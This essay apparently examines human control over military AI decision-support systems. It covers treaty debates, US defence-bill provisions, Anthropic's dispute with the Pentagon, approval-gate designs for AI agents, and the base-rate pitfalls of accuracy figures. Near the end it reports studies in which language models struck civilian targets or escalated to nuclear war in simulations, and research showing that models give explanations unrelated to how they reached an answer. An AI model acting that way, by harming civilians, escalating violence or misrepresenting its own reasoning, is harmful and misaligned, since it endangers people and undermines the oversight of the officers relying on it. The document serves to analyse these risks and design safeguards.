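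Austria, Brazil and Mexico are among the governments that have pressed for a treaty on autonomous weapons, and the ICRC and the UN secretary-general support one. Most supporters want it to ban some of these weapons and limit the use of others. The ICRC, for example, would ban those whose effects nobody can adequately predict and those designed or used to attack people, and would restrict where and for how long forces could use the rest. Supporters argue that existing law sets duties for attackers but does not specify how much control a person needs to fulfil them. They also worry that governments will find it much harder to give up these weapons once their forces depend on them.

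The United States, Russia, India and Israel have opposed binding rules. They hold, with differences of emphasis, that the law of war already applies to every weapon and that a new treaty would be premature. American officials have also argued that autonomous functions can spare civilians by making attacks more accurate, and that broad bans could block such improvements.

Existing law applies to every weapon, as opponents of a new treaty argue, but it has few rules about the time between a commander's launch of a weapon and the weapon's selection of a target. Two governments can accept the same legal duties and still disagree about whether a weapon may search a town for an hour on its own. A treaty would at least force them to settle the question or state openly that they had not.

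The term "meaningful human control" is itself disputed. The United States prefers "judgment", which an officer can exercise before launch, whereas "control" suggests some influence over the weapon after launch. Negotiators have tried wording that combines the two terms and lets the requirement vary with the circumstances.

For decision support, the choice between these words matters less than the definition of the weapons covered. The talks concern autonomous weapons, so they don't cover a system that sends every recommendation to an officer for approval, even if the officer approves all of them. Dorsey and Bo's objection to treating targeting software as a mere aid therefore has practical consequences, because a strong treaty along current lines could regulate a Patriot battery in auto-fire mode but not the program that ranked the shed.

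### Congress tries to extend the rules

In 2026 members of both chambers of the US Congress tried to write rules on military AI into the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets American defence policy. A statute would bind the defense secretary in a way that the directive doesn't.

A May 2026 draft of the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would give the defense secretary one year to revise Directive 3000.09 and related policies. The revised rules would have to cover AI systems intended to "support, recommend, or materially influence" operational decisions about the use of force. The draft names operational planning, target development, weaponeering (matching weapons to targets) and recommendations to engage. The phrase "materially influence" matters most because it could cover a program that never proposed a strike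 but supplied the casualty estimate a commander relied on.

In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change". He said the department had used many such systems to plan strikes in the war in Iran. In ordinary planning, he explained, people with different expertise check one another, whereas an AI system may take the same factors into account without anyone being able to follow how. Bill Bender, a retired general and former chief information officer of the Air Force, agreed that these tools need legislative oversight but feared missed opportunities if the controls were too tight. He expected the hard part to be loosening restrictions quickly enough as the technology improved.

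Bender's worry seems to have influenced the drafting somewhat, or at least the drafters shared it. The House text is broad but has few fixed requirements. The secretary would have to write rules on how operators can intervene and override a system, but those rules must be "realistic and combat-effective", and approval requirements must be "operationally responsive". The secretary would decide how to categorise systems and how much human involvement each category needs. The draft does not require human approval of a recommended strike. Operations already under way could continue while the department wrote the rules.

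The preceding section of the same draft would speed up adoption by creating a framework for putting new AI systems on the department's shared platforms within 30 days of their public release. A month is a short time to learn how a general-purpose model behaves when an analyst asks it about a target list, although the framework includes security testing and making a model available on a platform does not approve it for targeting. The proposal on Directive 3000.09 would partly compensate by requiring reports to Congress twice a year until the end of 2032 on which systems the department had approved, restricted or suspended.

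### The Kelly amendment

*Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reported that Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona had secured a provision in the Senate's text, based on the idea of responsibility, that was meant to keep people in authority over lethal force. Kelly had introduced the idea on 4 June as a separate bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), whose full text shows what "ultimate human responsibility" was supposed to mean.

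The bill defines "ultimate human responsibility" as the ability of a commander or operator "to exercise informed human agency". This means they must be able to understand the context in which the weapon operates, with training and design that support that understanding. They must also be able to supervise, intervene in or end the system's use of force, and to ensure that it complies with the law and the rules of engagement.

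Unlike Directive 3000.09, the bill applies to "any autonomous weapon system or artificial intelligence capability" that the department develops, buys or operates, which on its face includes a program that ranks targets. But much of the detail fits weapons better. The definition of ultimate human responsibility refers to a weapon system, and so do the requirements to let people supervise and halt one during a mission. A commander who can cancel a missile strike at any moment may satisfy these without knowing why the program chose the target.

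Other requirements would help with that. Systems would have to give operators enough information about their status and "decision logic" to understand and oversee them. They would also have to record target selection data, that logic and what the operators did, so that investigators could review a strike afterwards. Commanders and operators would be tested regularly on their ability to identify targets and assess threats manually. This is sensible, because an officer who can no longer do the work without the software would struggle to question it.

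The bill would also create a central store of incident reports, modelled on aviation safety reporting. It would include cases in which an AI capability selected a target inconsistent with the commander's intent or the rules of engagement, "regardless of whether engagement was ultimately executed". This may be the bill's most useful provision for decision support. If an analyst notices that the lorries are carrying grain and drops the shed from the list, nothing bad happens, so there would normally be no investigation. A record of such cases would show how often people correct the software and for what kinds of mistake.

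The design requirements have two large qualifications. The department only has to meet them "to the maximum extent practicable", and several apply only "when appropriate given system design". Some exception is reasonable, because a munition that flies beyond radio range cannot receive orders to stop. But the wording lets a designer leave out the radio link and then cite its absence as the reason nobody can intervene. The bill also requires independent certification, with adversarial testing, only for weapons that can select and engage targets without human supervision, so a program that makes recommendations would never need it.

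Kelly's text changed before it went into the defence bill. According to the Arms Control Association, the version that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June largely follows a bill from two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, but includes substantial parts of a bill that Kelly had developed with Representative Suhas Subramanyam. The Republican majority accepted it into the committee's base text. It would require the department to ensure that "personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment", which would put the directive's vague phrase into law, and it adds "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. It makes these phrases more specific by listing human supervision, a means of stopping the system, manual control as a fallback, monitoring data, and records of how the system selected targets. It would also bar AI from deciding to launch a nuclear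 weapon.

In the same text that would regulate autonomous weapons and military AI, the committee urges the department to "maximize uses" of them. The text would rely heavily on the Pentagon's operational testing office to confirm that systems work against an enemy who adapts, but that office faced a proposed budget cut of two-thirds in the same year.

Several Democrats offered rival bills. Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would set design and safety requirements for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. In *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) welcomed the Senate's steps but found important gaps in how they would protect civilians. In October, the Center for American Progress was still urging negotiators to put strong safeguards into the final act, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails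 on Military Use of AI*.

The House and Senate committees had, in effect, each drafted only part of a rule. The House draft covers the planning and targeting software that Directive 3000.09 leaves out, but lets the secretary decide what the software's users must do. The Senate text specifies more clearly what people must be able to do, but its wording mostly suits weapons.

### Where the defence bill stands

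MeriTalk reported that the House committee approved its bill by 44 votes to 12 on 4 June. The full House later passed a version. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared that version with the Senate committee's.

The latest text is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), stamped 8 December 2026, when it had no bill number. This new bill, named after the House committee's chairman, provides for a joint explanatory statement of the kind that accompanies a compromise between the chambers. Both chambers still had to pass it and the president had to sign it, so it had not yet made any of the proposals on human judgment law.

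Either committee's AI language may also have changed, since the December text departs from the drafts elsewhere. The House had proposed a "budget review and certification" for some research spending, and the corresponding section now has the weaker title "budget review and guidance". A similar change of one or two words in the AI provisions, say from "shall ensure" to "should consider", would determine whether they required anything. Directive 3000.09 remains the main American rule on human judgment in weapons until an act changes that.

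### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier can also try to restrict military uses of its AI by contract. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, did this by prohibiting the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 the Pentagon insisted that the company drop both restrictions and accept any lawful use, but Anthropic refused.

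Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, justified the company's restriction on weapons by arguing that current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without people, and that using them this way would endanger both soldiers and civilians. He did not reject autonomous weapons on principle, and accepted that they might one day be necessary for national defence. The company offered to work with the Pentagon to make them more reliable. It did not object to Claude being used for intelligence analysis or operational planning.

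The Pentagon replied that it had no intention of using AI for unlawful surveillance or for weapons without human involvement, but according to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'*, it wanted Anthropic's models for autonomous weapons and surveillance. Officials mainly argued that the armed forces, under the law and elected leaders, must decide how to use what they buy, and that a company should not be able to veto a military operation through its terms of service.

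This argument has considerable merit. Nobody elected Anthropic, a contract binds only one supplier, and a commander could reasonably fear a dispute over terms in the middle of a war. But the promise to stay within the law guarantees less than it seems to, because American law does not generally ban fully autonomous weapons. Directive 3000.09 permits them after review, and the Pentagon can change the directive. The Pentagon said it already observed the limit Anthropic was asking for, but it did not want anyone else to be able to enforce that limit.

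When the talks failed, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. That label usually goes to firms suspected of ties to hostile governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*). Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'* reports that she found no credible threat behind the designation and concluded that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for publicly criticising its position during the negotiations. Under the ruling, according to Popular AI's *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026), the Pentagon could still decide that Anthropic's restrictions made Claude unsuitable and buy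 another model, but it could not order other agencies to cut ties with the company or forbid contractors to do unrelated business with it.

The federal appeals court in Washington took a different view on 25 September. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the court upheld the supply-chain label, with one judge dissenting, and found "ample support" for it. This was a separate case, since that court does not hear appeals from California. Anthropic was considering its next step.

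Neither court had to decide how much human control a weapon needs. The dispute also hardly concerned decision support, because Anthropic's restriction on weapons applied where no person would make the decision. The company and the Pentagon could both accept Claude helping to prepare a strike that an officer then approved.

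## How is a system built to advise but not to act?

If the program that drafts a fire order can also send it, the requirement for human approval is only a written rule. An authority gate enforces that rule in software by preventing a recommendation from becoming an action until an authorised person approves it.

Much of the detailed design work comes from civilian computing, where companies let AI agents (programs that plan and carry out tasks by themselves) move money or change files. Emptying the wrong bank account does less harm than a mistaken strike, but the engineering problem is similar.

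### The parts of the gate

Building such a system starts with separate permissions. The recommending software can read images, rank targets and draft orders, but it has no credentials for sending an order to a gun. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, want models to produce "structured outputs, not executable commands". Under the rules in *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026), no component that learned its behaviour from data may authorise a consequential action or change the limits on its own autonomy. Those rules also don't let a good score make up for a failed check, so a model's 0.94 confidence could help staff decide what to look at first but could never authorise an action.

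Limits on who can change the settings matter because many gates can be turned off. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has five permission levels. According to *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026), they range from asking the user before any dangerous action to a mode with no gates.

Approval for a strike needs limits, or it could cover any later version of that strike. *Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes a single-use digital token that expires. The software calculates a short code from the action's type, target and settings. If any of these changes, the code no longer matches and the token is invalid. For a strike, the same method could fix the approving officer, target, place, weapon and deadline.

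An approval can also become wrong because the facts change after it is given. In the design in *Faramesh* (2026), after a person approves an action, the software reruns a final check on current information before releasing it, and the approval is only one input to that check. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) similarly treats a change in the target's state or in the freshness of the information as something that may require a new authorisation.

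Doubtful cases should go to someone more senior. Armies already have written rules for this, such as the casualty cutoff value that sends some strikes to a higher authority. Software can refer cases automatically. *ANASSA* (2026), a design for agents that work with maps and other spatial data, lists severity, uncertainty and conflicting evidence among the possible triggers. A trigger based on uncertainty may never fire if the software is wrong but reports high confidence, for example if it gives a 94% probability that the grain lorries carry rockets. A trigger based on consequences, such as homes nearby, is safer in this respect, although the software may also supply that estimate.

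Grave cases may need a second approver, much as EU law requires two people to verify some biometric matches. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme in which each named officer's approval contributes one share of a digital credential, and the action proceeds only when enough shares are combined. One hacked account therefore cannot authorise force. The paper's example pairs a commander with a legal officer. This would change the legal adviser's role from giving an opinion, as under NATO doctrine, to being able to block a strike.

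An abort control cancels an approval or stops an action already under way. The gate also keeps a log, which in *ANASSA* records the approver's identity and role, the time, the decision, any changes, the version approved and the evidence the approver viewed. An investigator could use the record of evidence to check whether the officer opened the imagery or approved from the summary, but not whether the officer understood it. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, want designers to require this kind of auditability from the start.

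### When nobody answers

Every gate needs a rule for what happens when the person reviewing an action does not respond. The action stops if the person is in the loop, because it requires their consent, but goes ahead if they are on the loop, because they have only a veto.

The civil designs mostly require a person's consent before the system acts. In *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), which concerns business software, the program ends or holds the operation if a request for approval times out. *Trust Is Not a Score* allows the system to defer or stop, but never to approve automatically.

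American policy accepts a veto rule for some weapons. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current text of Directive 3000.09, exempts some supervised defences from senior review, but these may select and engage only "materiel targets", meaning objects and not people. They protect bases, crewed platforms and some uncrewed vehicles from sudden or massed attacks. A veto rule makes sense for these defences because an incoming missile leaves seconds to respond, doing nothing may kill the crew, and a mistaken interception often destroys only an object. However, a radar can mistake a crewed aircraft for a missile.

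For the shed beside the railway, though, a wrong strike is worse than waiting, because waiting loses some hours and a wrong strike kills the neighbours. The default should guard against the worse mistake, which for planned strikes usually means requiring human consent.

Requiring consent carries its own risks. If a rocket launcher is about to fire on a town and the commander's radio is dead, the consent requirement leaves the town exposed. *Bounded Agents* would have the system refuse any action when data are missing or the log is unreachable. In war, an enemy could then stop strikes by jamming the network. Wei and Shu accept that a system that always refuses when something breaks may be safer than one that proceeds, but they call it "strategically brittle" if there is no replacement. They want forces to plan fallback modes in advance. A deputy who already holds delegated authority would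 also provide a fallback.

### A launcher moves after approval

Suppose that at 14:02 a commander approves an artillery strike on a lorry-mounted rocket launcher in a disused quarry. The approval names the commander, the vehicle and the munition, covers a circle 200 metres across, and expires at 14:20. Staff expect no civilian casualties because nobody lives nearby. The launcher drives off at 14:09 and stops beside a bakery in the next village at 14:13, and the gun crew is ready to fire at 14:14.

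The approval is void because the launcher has left the circle that the approval covers, even though the commander had the authority to approve the strike, the launcher is the same one, and six minutes remain.

How the gate detects that the launcher has moved depends on its design. If the targeting software updates the order with the launcher's new coordinates, the code on the approval token no longer matches and the gate blocks the order. If the software leaves the old coordinates in place, the code still matches, and the crew could shell an empty quarry or people who have just entered it. Preventing this requires a fresh check of the launcher's position, like the one in *Faramesh*. If the drone has lost sight of the launcher, the rule about missing data applies and the gate blocks the order.

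The launcher may still be a lawful target, so staff can ask for a new approval. They need a new casualty estimate first, and because there is a bakery next door, the request may have to go to a more senior officer. If they get no answer, the strike does not go ahead.

If the launcher instead moves only 80 metres, stays inside the circle and parks beside a bus, the vehicle, place and time still match the approval. The approval therefore stands unless the commander also made it conditional on there being no civilians nearby. Even with that condition, it lapses only if a sensor detects the bus. Blycha and colleagues concede that their own design does not constrain anything its drafters forgot to mention.

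The gate also cannot stop an ordinary shell once it has been fired, though an operator may still be able to call off a weapon with a data link. The Department of Defense requires testing and training to give "sufficient confidence" that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons will finish an engagement within a time and area that match the intentions of the commander and operator. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or get further input from the operator. Scharre (2023), of the think tank CNAS, noted that the limit on area was new that year and that the earlier text had limited only time. He also considered "sufficient confidence" a softer requirement than the earlier word, "ensure". Under the earlier text, if an unmanned platform lost communications, a semi-autonomous weapon on board could not attack targets that an authorised operator had not already selected.

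### Three proposed architectures

Wei and Shu think the phrase "human in the loop" is too vague to guarantee anything, and they set out four properties a system needs for people to keep authority over it.

- **Contestability:** authorised staff can reject or override an output without breaking the workflow.
- **Traceability:** staff can see which model, version, data and rules shaped the output.
- **Escalation:** ambiguous or high-consequence cases go automatically to a higher level of review.
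- **Non-self-execution:** an output cannot directly trigger a strike or another coercive act.

Contestability is easy to underrate. If the software has built the whole day's plan around destroying the shed, an officer who rejects that strike is left with no plan, which makes it hard to refuse even though the reject button works. None of the four properties deals with outdated approvals, so a system with all four could still fire at the launcher beside the bakery.

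Wei and Shu worry mainly about suppliers, because a company can change what a commander is able to do by updating a model, building refusals into it or withdrawing it. They therefore treat the model as a replaceable part and keep the approval rules and logs under state control. The Pentagon could then replace Claude with another model without changing the approval system.

Blycha and colleagues base their Autonomy Under Law Architecture on legal authority. A component called the legal interlock compares each act an agent proposes with rules that the responsible people have approved. It can allow the act, deny it, escalate it to a person or forward it to another control point. A learning component may add restrictions but never remove them. When a person approves an escalated act, the interlock carries out only that exact act. For military use, the rules can limit the area, the period and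 the types of target. A chip inside a drone could enforce the rules without a radio link, so the drone's authority would end at those limits.

Unlike Wei and Shu's design, this design needs no person at the moment of an "allow" verdict. A commander could approve a mission plan in the morning, and a weapon could attack under it in the afternoon. Blycha and colleagues describe this as judgment written in advance. They compare the commander to an investor who sets the prices at which shares will be bought and sold, and who is fairly held responsible for the resulting trades. Their design can require fresh approval for certain kinds of engagement, but someone has to specify which ones.

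The comparison with the investor works better for responsibility than for judgment. A share order depends on the price, which the software can read exactly, but whether an attack is lawful may depend on what is in the lorries and who is in the bakery.

Wei and Shu stay closer to the rule against machine authorisation, because in their workflow an output becomes a decision only when authorised people or institutions adopt it after review. But their authorisation layer accepts "human or institutional approval", which could in principle allow an institution to approve a whole class of strikes in advance.

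*A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026) sets stricter limits on force. Its design for the Brazilian armed forces gives agents the most freedom in administrative work, such as compiling maintenance data. At the tactical level, agents may only issue alerts and suggestions, and the design excludes any autonomous use of force. The paper also proposes testing a prototype in a simulated exercise to measure how often people override it and how long approvals take. These measurements would give some evidence of how people use the approval step in practice.

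### Proposals and working systems

Nobody has shown that any of these three architectures works in a military headquarters. Braga and colleagues have no prototype, Wei and Shu describe their argument as conceptual, and Blycha and colleagues illustrate theirs with a fictional search-and-rescue flight. The closest thing to a test is an Australian study that Blycha and colleagues describe. Kereopa-Yorke and Praino put a layer of fixed rules around four AI models that gave public-sector advice, and the layer declined high-risk questions or sent them to a person. It improved every model across about 12,600 scored responses, but its designers recommend it only for single-turn advice, not for agents that act.

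Approval points are common in civil products. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build agents, reports that most production systems let a person inspect, approve or reject proposed actions. The table shows how far each part of the gate has progressed in military use.

| Part of the gate | Status |
|---|---|
| Separate permissions to recommend and execute | In use, at least in outline: Maven passes fire orders to artillery only after a person approves |
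| Approval limited to one officer, target, place and time | Proposal for decision support; US policy requires limits on time and area for weapons |
| New check if the facts change | Proposal as an automatic rule; the law already requires attackers to call off an attack on a protected target |
| No action without an answer | In use on some weapons, such as a Patriot battery in manual mode |
| Second approver | Proposal for strikes that AI recommends |
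| Escalation | In use as a staff procedure; automatic routing is a proposal |
| Abort | US policy requires clear procedures for deactivating weapon functions |
| Log of what the approver saw | Proposal; NATO already requires records of decisions and advice |

A policy requirement does not prove that a particular weapon meets it, and the American directive covers only weapon systems. Public documentation of the gates inside military decision-support software is hard to find, so some of these proposals may already be in use in secret.

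### The choices made before the gate

Even when every part of the gate works, it ensures that nobody fires without the commander's consent but has no effect on which vehicles the software shows, in what order, or which options the software leaves out. The software may search through 4,000 vehicles and show the commander five, with the launcher at the top. It may then offer three ways to strike the launcher in the village, but no option to wait until the launcher leaves.

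Wei and Shu recognise part of this problem when they write that human oversight becomes "fragile" if outsiders, by which they mean suppliers, control the system's menu of options, refusals and defaults. A commander who cannot see the other 3,995 vehicles has the same difficulty even when the army wrote the software itself.

Villar, in *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, a 2026 article, goes further and argues that approving a target profile made by a machine is not legal judgment. A civilian who takes a direct part in the fighting loses protection only while doing so, so an attacker has to know what the person is doing and in what circumstances. In Villar's account, targeting software does not pass on this information. It selects features classed as relevant, correlates them and produces a target ready for attack, though the features may have no bearing on the law. For example, a doctor who changes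 phones often and visits a certain house at night may match the pattern of a fighter, and the officer who approves his profile never had the facts needed to tell the difference. Villar concludes that the officer's presence gives the system undeserved legitimacy.

A staff officer might answer that commanders have always relied on other people to filter information, and that if this rules out legal judgment, few generals have ever exercised it. Analysts watch hours of drone footage, discard most of it and write two pages. The general then approves a target from those pages without having seen the footage.

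This reply would defeat an objection to all filtering, but Villar's objection is narrower. Villar accepts that people can still assess information for themselves when a tool merely gathers and presents it, but objects to software that generates the target. However, staff generate targets too. An intelligence cell that nominates the shed has reached a conclusion and put it to the commander. Villar's argument succeeds only if the cell and the software differ in some other way.

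A human analyst differs from an AI model in several ways. A commander can ask the analyst why a shed is on a target list and what nearly kept it off. The analyst knows what the list is for, also has legal duties, and can raise doubts that nobody asked about. Analysts in different headquarters also make different mistakes, whereas forty headquarters that use the same model may all miss the same thing.

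But people do not always have the advantage in these respects. Analysts sometimes leave out what their superiors would dislike, and they may not remember why they dropped a report. Software can store every candidate it rejected, and Braga and colleagues would require it to present the chain of evidence with each recommendation. An officer with those records and time to read them might learn more about what the software left out than about what the analysts left out.

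Villar is therefore right about an officer who receives little more than a profile. The argument is weaker where analysts treat the profile as a lead, gather the context themselves and submit the file to a targeting board, because people can then make the legal judgment from facts they have checked. Villar argues from how such systems work and does not measure which situation is more common. The line between presenting information and generating targets is also blurred, since a system that shows only five of 4,000 vehicles on a map has already done much of the selecting.

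One remedy is to add human checks earlier in the process. Assaad and Dorsey want people to have control at each stage, from target development and validation to engagement and later assessment, with the authority to question or override the system's suggestions. An analyst could then drop the launcher, or add a vehicle the software had ranked 60th, before the list reached the commander. Staff could also review a random sample of the candidates the software rejected.

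Each extra gate takes time, and *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* warns that users who face too many prompts start to approve them by reflex. Gates can also end up in the wrong place when a system's use changes. Assaad and Dorsey point out that Maven began as a tool for analysing video and became a targeting system as its operators experimented with it. An approval step suited to labelling video would have come too late, or not at all, for choosing what to attack.

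## What is wrong with treating a system as an oracle?

An approval gate ensures that a person decides, but that person must still judge how far to believe the recommendation. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) gives commanders a simplified guide to making that judgement. It begins with Croesus, the king of Lydia, who asked an oracle whether to attack Persia. When the oracle said he would destroy a great empire, he attacked and destroyed his own.

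The oracle correctly told Croesus that an empire would fall but did not specify whose, and he assumed the answer he hoped for. A commander can similarly read what they hope for into a percentage on a screen.

The guide sets three tests for a decision-support system. The first, scope, is whether the system has a clearly defined job that its users understand. The second, data, is whether the training data support its conclusions. The third, human-machine interaction, is whether users understand the outputs, and what they and the system can do together. *AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025) kept all three tests a year later. These systems can clarify some decisions and mislead in others, and neither version tells commanders to avoid them.

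### Outside the conditions a system learned in

Narrow tools are the easiest to trust. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* gives the example of a program that uses an image to work out which areas a sniper at a given point could see. Engineers can check its answers by going to that point and looking. But some companies have demonstrated something like an all-purpose "battle buddy", a chatbot that identifies enemy units, looks up facts, analyses intelligence, drafts plans and sends commands to a drone. Nobody can test it on everything an officer might ask. Probasco and colleagues expect users to try such systems on untested tasks, partly because a system that converses seems like a companion.

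Even a narrow tool can fail when conditions differ from those in its training data. Models that had successfully predicted shopping, traffic and supply chains began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. A program trained to spot flooded buildings in overhead images of Houston would not necessarily work in Germany, where the landscape looks different. Similarly, a model trained to recognise rocket stores in a desert campaign might be unreliable when used to assess a railway shed in farming country at harvest time. Its users may not notice, because a score of 0.94 looks the same on the screen in both places.

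### Scarce and deceptive data

Weather forecasts are reliable only about a week ahead, even though forecasters understand the physics and have enormous quantities of measurements from the same atmosphere they are trying to predict.

Someone who wants to predict uprisings has far fewer examples to learn from. Social media and news reports supply plenty of text, but the uprisings number in the hundreds at most. Developers sometimes make up for missing data with simulations. That works well for missiles and ships, whose mechanics engineers understand and can test, but nobody has an equally reliable model of how a crowd decides to revolt. Where examples are this scarce, Probasco and colleagues prefer traditional intelligence analysis, because an analyst can draw on knowledge of the particular country.

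War data are also lopsided. A unit with a bad radio link may be missing from the data, while a single busy sensor can fill the system with reports from one valley and make it seem more important than it is. Some enemies hide better than others, and some plant false evidence. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence in war* adds that if AI becomes good at solving a problem, a clever adversary will try to change the problem. For example, if lorries at night attract air strikes, the enemy can start moving rockets by day in bakery vans. The model would still flag lorries at night, but a growing share of them would be carrying harmless cargo such as grain.

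Leaders turn to AI to reduce their uncertainty about the battlefield, but they then have to wonder whether the AI has failed, according to an analysis by CSET, the Georgetown University centre that published the 2025 report.

### Uncertainty that more data cannot remove

More data cannot remove all uncertainty, though some military writing treats uncertainty as a shortage of data. Probasco and colleagues quote a Russian text that credits AI with "eliminating uncertainty in situation assessment". They counter that someone who tosses a fair coin thousands of times becomes very sure that it lands heads half the time but gets no better at predicting the next toss.

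A commander faces both kinds of uncertainty. The cargo in the lorries at the shed is already fixed, so a drone or an informant might identify it. But the enemy may not have decided where to move next week, in which case there is no fact to discover yet. More surveillance can narrow the possibilities, but a sensible plan has to allow for the prediction being wrong.

Forecasting an opponent's actions from its past behaviour is especially risky when its circumstances change. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) had three AI models play rival leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises and predict each other's moves. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games with no deadline. In one game with a deadline, Gemini 3 Flash noted GPT-5.2's habit of making threats it did not carry out, and predicted a conventional attack on the final turn. GPT-5.2 instead chose a large nuclear campaign, which a random accident,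 generated by the game's rules, then escalated to all-out nuclear war. Gemini had described its opponent's record accurately, but its forecast failed because GPT-5.2 was about to lose and had less reason to hold back. Games between programs provide little evidence about how generals behave.

### What "90% accurate" hides

A system can pass all its tests and still be wrong about most of the people it flags. In a hypothetical district of 100,000 people, 2% are combatants. A system that flags 90% of the combatants and mistakenly flags 5% of the civilians would flag 1,800 combatants and 4,900 civilians.

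| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combatants | 1,800 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Civilians | 4,900 | 93,100 | 98,000 |
| Total | 6,700 | 93,300 | 100,000 |

Only 1,800 of the 6,700 flags are right, which is about 27%. The same result follows from the rates alone:

(0.90 × 0.02) ÷ (0.90 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) ≈ 0.27

Civilians outnumber combatants by 49 to one, so a small error rate among civilians produces more flags than a high success rate among combatants.

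When the system is called "90% accurate", the figure is the share of combatants whom it flags. An officer needs to know what share of flagged people are combatants, and will probably mistake the 90% for that figure. Accuracy can also mean the share of all 100,000 people whom the system classifies correctly. By that measure the system scores 94.9%, but a program that never flagged anyone would score 98%.

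Testing can hide the problem. If the developers tried the system on a file containing equal numbers of combatants and civilians, about 95% of its flags would be right. They could report that figure honestly, but only 27% of its flags would be right in the district, even with the same software and error rates.

A flag is still useful because it raises the chance that a person is a combatant from 2% to 27%. That may well justify an analyst's time, but it is far too low to justify an attack. If the analyst then applied a second check with the same error rates, and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, it would flag 1,620 of the combatants and 245 of the civilians again. About 87% of the people flagged by both checks would then be combatants. But if both checks rely on the same phone records, the second will repeat many of the first one's mistakes and the figure may hardly improve.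 The ICRC's advice to check an output against another source therefore depends on that source being independent.

A real force would not know the 2% or the 5% with any confidence. It could estimate them, but an approver who sees only "90%" has no reason to ask for the estimates.

### How the wording changes the question

Probasco and colleagues think the line between describing a situation and predicting the future often depends on the wording of a system's output. In their example, a screen could show "there is a 90% chance of an uprising", or it could show that in 90% of past cases with the same three indicators, observers recorded social unrest within a certain number of weeks.

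With the first version, a commander can only believe the number or not, but the second version also lets them question the evidence behind it. Ninety per cent of past cases might mean nine out of ten, which is weak evidence. The cases might come from countries quite unlike this one, or someone might have chosen the indicators after seeing where the uprisings happened. "Unrest" may also include many events that nobody would call an uprising.

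Better wording does not repair bad data, and a hurried reader may still take the new wording to mean the same as the old. Rewording would help most in cases like the invented district, where the label "combatant: 90%" could become "about 27 in 100 people flagged here are combatants", and few officers would approve a strike on that figure alone.

### Fluent errors and invented reasons

Large language models, which generate text after training on vast amounts of it, can state false things in confident, well-organised prose, so an officer cannot tell whether a summary is sound by how it reads. Older software often failed visibly, for example by leaving a field blank or showing an absurd number.

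AI systems can also give false reasons for their answers. Probasco and colleagues cite research by Turpin and others showing that a model's explanation may not reflect what produced its answer, and tends to fit what the user expects. Other work they cite found that such explanations can make people more willing to accept a wrong recommendation. This adds to the automation bias that experimenters have measured with simpler advice.

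Suppose an officer asks why a shed is on the target list, and the model outputs that the lorries arrive at night and sit low on their axles, as they would if they carried rockets. A human analyst who said this would normally have looked at the axles, but the model may have produced the sentence because it is the kind of thing analysts write. The officer therefore has to check the imagery, which the system was supposed to make unnecessary.

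### Language models in simulated wars

In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) tested how language models behave when a scenario involves killing people. Drinkall ran 90 simulations of an air conflict among six invented nations, 30 each with GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1. In each simulation, one model played all six nations for 14 turns, choosing from 30 actions ranging from diplomacy to air strikes. Drinkall varied the region and gave each civilian or dual-use target a casualty figure based on three past attacks, such as 5 for a bridge and 210 for a hospital.

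All three models attacked purely civilian targets, LLaMA-3.1 in two-thirds of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini-2.5 in a sixth. The average number of such strikes per simulation was 3.47 for LLaMA-3.1, 1.50 for GPT-4o and 0.90 for Gemini-2.5, although only the difference between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5 was statistically significant. The average casualty figure for a strike on a civilian or dual-use target rose from 16.5 in the first four turns of a crisis to 27.7 in the last five.

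Drinkall acknowledges that half the available actions were attacks, which may have encouraged the models to attack, and that no human players took part for comparison. The models also played governments rather than advising a commander. The results therefore cannot show how often a headquarters tool would propose bombing a hospital, but they do suggest that choosing a supplier partly means choosing how much risk to civilians to accept.

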